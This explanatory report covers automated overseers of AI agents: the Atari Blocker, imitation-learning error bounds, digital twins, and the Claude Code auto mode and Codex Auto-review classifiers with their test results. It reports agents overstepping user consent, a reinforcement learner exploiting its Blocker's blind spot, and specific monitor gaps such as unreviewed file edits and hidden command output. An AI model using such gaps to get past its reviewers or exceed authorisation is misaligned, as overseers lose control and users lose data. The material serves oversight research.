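| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | 4 to 4.5 hours | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | About 4.5 hours | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 4.5 hours, plus 20 minutes correcting labels | More than 10,000 (5 per 1,000 frames) | 1 per 10,000 frames |

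The Pong Blocker also worked on players the person had never watched, including one that had earned points for entering the forbidden zone.

The researchers also let some players continue without a Blocker and penalized them heavily for each catastrophe. These players never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, as the player made the mistake less often, it also received the penalty less often, forgot what it had learned and made the mistake again. Its attempts became rarer only when the researchers stopped training it. A player like this needs an overseer permanently, which is a good reason to automate the overseer's job.

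### How the Road Runner player got past it

In Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote. A player can score more by dying at a certain moment on the first level, because it then repeats that level instead of moving on to a harder one. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the player learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker had probably been trained on few images like this, and it let the player die. The death rate averaged 2 per 1,000 frames, compared with 5 for a player with no oversight.

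The player tried moves partly at random and repeated those that earned points, so it in effect searched for the Blocker's mistakes without any plan to deceive. The Blocker's average accuracy on past frames could not have revealed this problem, because the player learned to spend its time in the situation that the Blocker misjudged.

The researchers then reviewed the 20,000 training frames and found errors in the human labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level. Some of the Blocker's failures therefore came from the people it copied. Even the improved version would allow about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

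Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method needs by multiplying the time per decision by the number of decisions per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little under four and a half hours. The work was this quick only because a beginner attempts catastrophes often. Once the Pong player had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching.

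In the game Montezuma's Revenge, players take very long to reach some of the dangerous places, so the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments. One remedy they suggest is to use players that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is still there to label them. A model trained to imitate a coding agent's user would also have few dangerous actions to learn from, since a competent agent rarely takes them.

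### Later blockers

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the human overseer's work. Their learner first built a model of how its surroundings respond and used it to plan ahead, so it needed less trial and error. They compared it with an ordinary learner in two simple grid worlds where some squares were fire or water. A person blocked bad moves for up to 1,000 steps, then a model trained to copy those decisions took over.

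| Catastrophes during training | No blocker | With blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, fire world | 162 | 54 |
| Ordinary learner, water world | 188 | 157 |
| Planning learner, fire world | 49 | 7 |
| Planning learner, water world | 100 | 22 |

The planning learner with a blocker did best in both worlds. But these totals are hard to reconcile with the blockers' test results. On water-world decisions set aside for testing, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the ordinary learner's play caught 96% of the bad moves, and one trained on the planning learner's play caught all of them. If each learner used the blocker trained on its own play, the ordinary learner's catastrophes fell by only 16% with a blocker that had caught 96% of bad moves in the test. One possible reason is that the test decisions resembled the training decisions, while the learner later got into other situations. The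 blockers also stopped many harmless moves, which made up 30% of the first blocker's stops in the test and 19% of the second's.

*UniIntervene* (2026) applies the idea to robots. A model decides when a robot's attempt needs correcting and works out the correction from earlier human interventions, and people handle the cases it cannot resolve. The robots succeeded more often with far fewer human interventions. But the system is mainly meant to catch slow, unproductive attempts, which were a bigger problem for its developers than catastrophic failures. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a model can catch rare dangers.

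*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a robot's operator is about to step in. The robot uses this prediction when choosing its next movement, but the researchers keep it out of the reward that teaches the robot the long-term value of its actions. They warn that including it would spread "operator habits" through the robot's value estimates. For example, an operator who nervously takes over too early could teach the robot that a harmless movement is bad.

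### How copying errors grow

The Blocker failed in a situation that its training had not covered. Copies tend to end up in such situations, for reasons that can be shown mathematically. Suppose a program copies an expert's actions and gets one in 1,000 wrong in the situations the expert reaches. If each mistake had no further effect, a task of 100 steps would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. But a mistake can take the program into a situation the expert never reached, where it has no examples to follow and so may get every remaining step wrong.

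*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) expresses this with T for the number of steps and ε for the error rate. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so plain copying can add up to T²ε mistakes. The paper also cites an example in which each answer depends on the one before, so a mistake makes all later answers wrong until another mistake cancels it. The table applies the paper's formulas to an error rate of one in 1,000.

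| Steps in the task | Mistakes if each has no further effect (Tε) | Mistakes in the example | Upper limit for plain copying (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

More recordings of the expert may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to copy a person's steering in a racing game, and extra laps did not stop it falling off the track because they were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to copy it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

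Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), keeps the expert available during training. The copy plays, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the copy reached, and the copy trains again on all the examples collected. In the racing game, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. With enough rounds, the number of added mistakes grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most mistakes one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the task, as in the table's second column. If a single action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. Asking the expert afterwards therefore helps least with irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy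 of a file.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying can do better than this theory suggested. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the copy uses one set of rules throughout and is trained with a suitable measure of error, its losses need not grow faster than in proportion to T. If the expert is inconsistent, losses that grow with T² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. This exception is discouraging for oversight, because a tired user may approve a command in the afternoon that they refused in the morning.

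These results are about programs that copy actions. An approval program only approves or rejects requests, but its decisions also affect which requests come next. Suppose a user would never have let an agent work on the shared server, and the imitator wrongly allows it once. The agent may then make 50 more requests about that server, and the imitator has no verdicts from this user to guide it.

### Imitators that ask

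A copy could avoid some of these mistakes by asking before it acts in an unfamiliar situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this. It starts with a large collection of possible models of the person and gives more weight to those that fit the person's choices so far. It then takes each possible action with the lowest probability given by any model that still has substantial weight. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person instead of acting.

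Suppose two models of a developer are still plausible. One gives a 95% chance that the developer would approve a certain command and a 5% chance of refusal, while the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so it approves with a probability of 60% and refuses with a probability of 5%. The remaining 35% is the probability that it asks the developer. If both models gave 95% for approval, it would never ask.

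In the researchers' toy example, the imitator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the human agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

The researchers prove that the imitator asks the person less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. They also prove that the true description of the person very probably always stays among the models the imitator considers. As long as it does, any event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. DAgger's guarantees require a world that restarts after each attempt, as when a racing game puts the kart back on the track after a fall. These guarantees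 do not, so they can also apply where mistakes are permanent, such as deleting a company's database.

With the toy example's settings, if all the models start out equally likely, the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most about one in 190 million. But the limit on asking (technically, on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking) is about 2 followed by 50 zeros, far more than the 32,768 steps in the run. The limit on unlikely events contains the same huge constant. The theorems therefore describe the very long run, and experiments are needed to show whether the imitator is useful within a lifetime.

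Cohen and colleagues also assume that one of the models describes the person exactly, which they accept is often unrealistic. If every plausible model is wrong in the same way, their predictions match and the imitator doesn't query the person.

Even a model that copies an overseer's decisions correctly protects only against what the overseer would have prevented. A model trained to copy Anthropic's testers, for example, would usually approve a clearly dangerous command without asking.

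### Simulating a particular person

The imitators described so far learned from one person's decisions about one kind of task. A language model could instead read a lot about a person and predict their answers to new questions. Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin, and several have tested how closely it matches the person.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, including the General Social Survey, which asks about attitudes and circumstances. They took that survey again two weeks later. The figures below come from a revision of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model.

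| Method of prediction | Match with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradict themselves on about a fifth of the questions, so it makes sense to compare simulations with people's own consistency of 79.5%. An earlier version of the study reported that simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but in the revised data, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview alone close half of the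 gap, and those based on both the interview and survey answers close two-thirds.

This improvement did not extend to what people did with money. In five economic games with real payments, the simulations based on the interview and surveys had an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much less individual detail in digital twins, which are language models given a person's earlier answers. The researchers invited participants from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions, to take part in 19 new studies. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 would mean that every answer was exactly right, and random answers scored 0.629. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the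 person and 0.746 with demographic details alone, so hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing on this measure.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who did so too. The average correlation was 0.20, so a twin's answer accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Demographic details alone gave a correlation of 0.145. A study can report a much higher correlation if it instead compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also draws this distinction. For example, most developers are more willing to let an agent read a file than delete one. A model that captured only this tendency would match the pattern of each developer's verdicts fairly well, even though it made the same predictions for every developer.

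Twins can be useful for estimating averages even when they are wrong about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove all information about who thinks what. In the paper's own tests, twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving little information about which people differ from the average. Newer models and richer personal data helped in some respects but did not reliably fix this. The averages can also be inaccurate. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 64% of the measures, and the typical error was about what one would expect from asking only ten people.

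Park and colleagues may have got better results partly because they used a stronger model and partly because their questions were easier. Although they removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interviews, the interviews still stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. A model trained to imitate an overseer would face both kinds of question. It could learn a developer's verdict on routine deletions from earlier ones, but it would have much less evidence about what the developer would decide when an agent did something dangerous for the first time.

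### Why agreement does not measure checking

A model that copied a person's decisions perfectly could still be a poor overseer. Suppose coding agents make 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Their users approve 97% of all requests, as Claude Code's users do, and refuse 14 of the dangerous ones, roughly the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The users therefore also refuse 2,986 harmless requests, perhaps because they wanted the work done differently. The table compares four programs that could replace these users.

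| Program | Agreement with the users | Dangerous requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97.0% | 0 of 100 |
| Copies every refusal of a harmless request but approves all dangerous ones | 99.99% | 0 of 100 |
| Copies the users perfectly | 100% | 14 of 100 |
| Stops 90 dangerous requests, including the users' 14, and nothing else | 96.9% | 90 of 100 |

The checker that is by far the best agrees least with the users' decisions, so a company that chose its stand-in by agreement would reject it in favour of a program that approves everything. Agreement is still worth measuring if the aim is to spare users from questions they would answer the same way every time. But dangerous requests are so rare that they barely affect agreement, and a program that catches the ones users missed gets a lower score for doing so.

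A model trained to copy an overseer can miss more or fewer dangerous commands than the overseer does. Suppose an overseer refuses a recognisable kind of dangerous command 70% of the time and approves the rest by accident. A program that always gives the more likely verdict would refuse every one, because refusal is still the more common verdict. Saunders and colleagues used something similar when they looked for labelling errors in the frames where the Blocker and the person disagreed. If the overseer refuses only 14% of these commands, the same rule would do worse than the overseer and stop none of them, because approval is then the more likely verdict.

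A designer could compensate with a low threshold like the Blocker's. If users refuse a dangerous kind of command 14% of the time and ordinary commands 3% of the time, a program that stops anything with an estimated chance of refusal above 10% could stop every command of the dangerous kind. But the program would first have to learn which commands have the higher rate. In the example, it has only 14 refusals of dangerous commands to learn from. These are probably spread over several kinds of danger, and they are mixed with 2,986 refusals that users made for other reasons. The program would also stop harmless commands that users often refuse as a matter of taste.

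A threshold also cannot help with requests whose danger users never notice, because users approve them as readily as harmless ones. Finding out how many of these requests an imitator lets through requires testing it on requests known to be dangerous from evidence other than the users' verdicts.

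## Software that approves an AI agent's actions in the user's place

A program that learns only from users' clicks also learns their habit of approving dangerous commands. The stand-ins built by Anthropic (auto mode in Claude Code) and OpenAI (Auto-review in its coding agent Codex) instead give a language model written rules about dangerous actions. The model judges whether the user agreed to the specific action, then approves or refuses it. Both companies have tested their reviewers on actions already known to be dangerous, so the results measure how well the reviewers catch such actions as well as how well they agree with users.

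### How auto mode decides

Most of an agent's actions never reach the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order.

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules that are broad enough to let almost anything run, such as one that allows every Python command.
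2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to a short list of protected files, including the agent's own settings, go to the classifier.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier. This is mostly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns of the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

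Anthropic exempts ordinary edits from review because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can inspect and reverse a change. The exemption also avoids delaying routine coding.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the actions the agent has requested, apart from simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive the output of commands either, because hostile text from outside usually enters there. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and output, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

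Under this design, the classifier doesn't see what the agent has found. If an agent looks up a job's number and then cancels that job, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from the look-up or the agent made it up. Some newer features compensate for this. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for any and passes the result to the classifier. For certain sweeping deletions, if the target appears only in output the classifier never received, the classifier blocks the deletion until somebody writes out the exact location.

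Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that some blocks, such as the one on sending data to outsiders, apply regardless of what the user wants, while the user can override others by specifically describing the action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have looked at it. The classifier enforces such a limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. A written rule that requires a prompt is not lost this way.

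The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material in the second stage, this time reasoning before it decides.

After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In an unattended run, no user is there to answer the prompts. In March 2026, such a run ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and keeps working, so repeated blocks in those runs no longer bring in a person.

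### What the second stage costs

Anthropic's March 2026 results show what each stage contributes on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

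The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40. Because it can only release actions that the first stage flagged, it was also bound to raise the miss rate. On the real cases, it released about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are overeager. The first stage alone would stop about 9 of them along with 849 harmless actions, while both stages together would stop about 8 along with 40 harmless ones. Missing one more overeager action to avoid some 800 false alarms seems worthwhile, particularly because of the limit of 20 blocks. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 reviewed actions at the first stage's false alarm rate, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

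The size of the sacrifice is uncertain, however, because both miss rates come from few cases. The 17% is based on only 9 misses, and its plausible range is about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% has a plausible range of about 2% to 17%. The 6.6% also doesn't match a whole number of misses, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't say.

Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for software to recognise too.

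In most of the misses, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to, rather than how dangerous the action was. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the shared code.) In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed the benefits. The problem may be partly unavoidable, because people often give instructions without having decided exactly what they cover.

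### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can change files only in a specified folder and has no network access. It needs approval to do anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent now answers those requests for the user. The second agent considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action.

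In an example of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals. After the other three it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from OpenAI's own staff, which is a measure of convenience rather than safety. More importantly, it refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. OpenAI created these cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

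Auto-review's 90% catch rate on invented cases doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which caught 83% of real overeager actions. Auto mode caught 94% of the artificial leaks. The leaks were a different kind of danger, so the gap between auto mode's two rates doesn't measure how much easier invented cases are, but it is a reason not to expect Auto-review to catch 90% of real ones.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI does not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees. Auto-review also receives no information about what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the files it is allowed to change. It is not meant to stop an agent that deliberately hides its purpose, since the agent's request might look harmless. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for such cases, including of the agent's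 reasoning.

One test ran both products on the same cases. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to try 72 prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads) ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attempts succeeded with no reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review, so Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it. The results therefore reflect the agents' own resistance more than the quality of their reviewers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

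### The test with 1,053 people

Neither set of company figures discussed so far compares the software with a human reviewer. Anthropic published that comparison in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, and an October update to Anthropic's announcement extends the default to most of its Claude apps. The evidence therefore concerns a change that affects many users.

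In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode had let through. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and nothing dangerous ran when they approved a command, because the researchers had changed only the text of the prompt.

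People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Even early in a session, people approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, and shorter sessions or regular breaks would leave much of the problem in place.

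With this many testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way. The doubts are about how well the experiment represents real use. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were also *clearly* dangerous. Such a command contains all the information a language model needs to recognise the danger, and users gain little from their main advantage, which is knowing what they meant.

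Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells an agent that becomes more useful the longer it can run alone, and it reports in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The company chose the commands, the testers and the outcome to report. It did not report false alarm rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the higher catch rate came with more false alarms. These concerns don't make the 75-point gap implausible, but they make it unwise to treat 13.6% as a measure of what people can do.

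The announcement includes a second comparison, from real use in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The sessions had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and the model graded how much harm each one did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

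Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but users chose their own mode. Those who had chosen auto mode by June may have had safer tasks or better habits. Both percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each kind. If, for illustration, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 seriously harmful ones with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, which would reverse the ranking. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they cannot establish it.

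Anthropic's other argument rests on users approving 97% of prompts. A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. They do suggest that users engage more when asked about a plan than about a single command.

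### People who know they are supervising

Human reviewers did much better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

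| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One clearly dangerous command during a coding task | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, conventional prompt | 12 requests, half of them unsafe | 45% |
| Yan's participants | 18 actions, 7 beyond the task | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, assembled evidence | 12 requests, half of them unsafe | 76% |

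The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different requests and defined bad requests differently. But the reviewers who did better had reviewing as their main task and saw bad requests often, whereas the testers saw one while doing other work. The testers' situation resembles how developers use coding agents, so the testers are a fair baseline for ordinary use but a poor one for people whose job is to review.

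Even the 59.6% may understate how well Yan's participants protected themselves. One of the 7 actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many would presumably have welcomed the call, and 88% allowed it. Participants as a whole blocked the other 6 actions 68% of the time.

Yan also tested a different kind of stand-in, a language model that had sorted the 18 actions in advance. It let 8 run and referred 10 to the user, made up of all 7 that overstepped and 3 that the task required. Participants who received these referrals approved 46% of the overstepping actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by participants who saw every action, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 had not made them stricter. A model that refers doubtful actions to the user can lose much of its benefit if the user then approves them.

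A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose to be asked in 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions that came up. Overall they blocked about 40% of such actions, the lowest share of the three groups. This suggests that letting users state their wishes beforehand is not enough, though one short simulation with invented accounts is weak evidence.

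### Requests that leave the limits open

The March results had shown that auto mode was weakest on consent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness with 128 requests they wrote for routine maintenance. Each request made the aim clear but did not fully specify the target, scope or risk of the action. An agent in auto mode carried out the requests, and the researchers judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something.

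Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Many of the 253 actions were harmless, and that rate excludes them.

| | Should have been stopped | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 27 | 64 |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Total | 142 | 27 | 115 |

Nearly half of the misses never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder, which Anthropic exempts. The problem was worst when the task was to clear away files left over from building a program, where auto mode's miss rate was 92.9%. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Anthropic assumes that such edits are easy to reverse, but that is less reassuring when another program acts on the edited file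 before anyone checks it.

Sending every edit to the classifier would have helped only modestly. It missed 70% of the harmful actions it did review, and at that rate it would have caught about 15 of the 51 edits, raising the overall catch rate from 19% to 30%. It also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it reviewed, so on these requests it had trouble telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones, rather than simply being too lenient.

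Ji and colleagues rightly say that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different material. They made their requests deliberately ambiguous, while Anthropic used 52 cases that somebody had already recognised as overstepping. Neither rate applies to ordinary work, where most requests are probably clearer than those in the benchmark. The benchmark also depends on the researchers' view of what a vague request authorises, and users might sometimes disagree. But such disagreements could not easily explain a miss rate as high as 70% on reviewed actions.

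Anthropic has changed auto mode considerably since that test in April. The classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, and has many more rules. Some apply directly to vague requests to tidy up, such as a rule that blocks an agent from deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Other changes give the agent more freedom. For example, it can now publish its work to any branch of the project, including the main one, unless another rule applies. Ordinary edits in the project folder still skip the classifier.

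Some evidence suggests the classifier has improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, supplied Anthropic with artificial failures and attacks, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These cases differed from the ambiguous requests, so the result doesn't show how auto mode would now do on those.

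### Judging a command by what it does

A reviewer can understand the user perfectly and still not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another the project's own instructions make the same command delete the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command has to treat both cases the same way.

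The researchers tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which careless work would cause a specific harm. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% when its actions needed no approval. On 102 further tasks, which hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Auto mode also reduced the share of the first set of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

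These figures do not describe Anthropic's shipped product, because the researchers used another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which may account for part of each gap. The limitation in auto mode's design still applies to Anthropic's product, because its classifier receives no command output either.

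Wu and colleagues propose a reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records what changed, which secrets the command read and whether it tried to reach the network. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and restores the earlier state if it refuses. In one task, a user asked for a database update, but the project's update command also deleted three tables. Auto mode let the command run. Caper detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and refused. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

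To see how much the evidence mattered, the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept Claude Code, the agent and the reviewing model the same. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. They also paired each hidden danger with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Their reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the record of effects and 1.0% with it. Hossain and colleagues had found that people, too, catch more when they can see an action's overall effect, but the people in their study also refused more harmless requests.

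The researchers designed both Caper and the second set of tasks, so an independent test might be less favourable. Caper works only for effects it can contain. It can't try out and reverse a message to a customer or a change on somebody else's server, so it has to cut off the network and judge the attempt. A program might also behave differently the second time it runs. For damage to local files, though, the experiment suggests that seeing a command's consequences more clearly can help more than reading the command more strictly.

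### Reviewing finished work instead of steps

When software approves an agent's steps, people tend to review the result. Anthropic reports that Adobe uses auto mode for agents that build and check web pages, and engineers receive finished pull requests. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work on research problems overnight and have pull requests ready by morning. Developers at either company no longer refuse individual commands, but they can still reject the work.

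Reviewing the pull request is a useful check on the agent's code, and often a better place for human judgment than a prompt about one command, but it is a weak check on everything else the agent did. If the agent deleted something on a server along the way, the pull request won't show it, and rejecting the pull request won't restore what was deleted. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so a misunderstanding that the user could have corrected in a sentence may last until the work is finished.

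Auto mode also doesn't guarantee that a person reviews the code. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default blocks an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. But it normally allows the agent to publish changes directly to the main branch without a pull request. A company can close this gap by protecting the branch or by adding a rule that always prompts the user. Anthropic explains how to require a prompt before every publication or pull request while auto mode handles the rest. This safeguard depends on the user reading the prompt more carefully than the testers read theirs.

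## Whether two checkers miss the same errors

A user who runs auto mode but asks to be prompted before every publication has two checkers for that step, the classifier and themselves. If either can stop the action, a dangerous one gets through only when both miss it. How often that happens depends on how many dangerous actions each misses and whether they tend to miss the same ones.

### The chance that both miss

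If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first let through, so 1% of dangerous requests get past both. The figure is higher if their misses are correlated, meaning that both overlook the same requests more often than they would by chance.

To calculate by how much, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂. Multiplying the two checkers' results gives 1 only when both miss, so the average of this product is the joint miss rate. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the joint miss rate equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a result that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). This gives:

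chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

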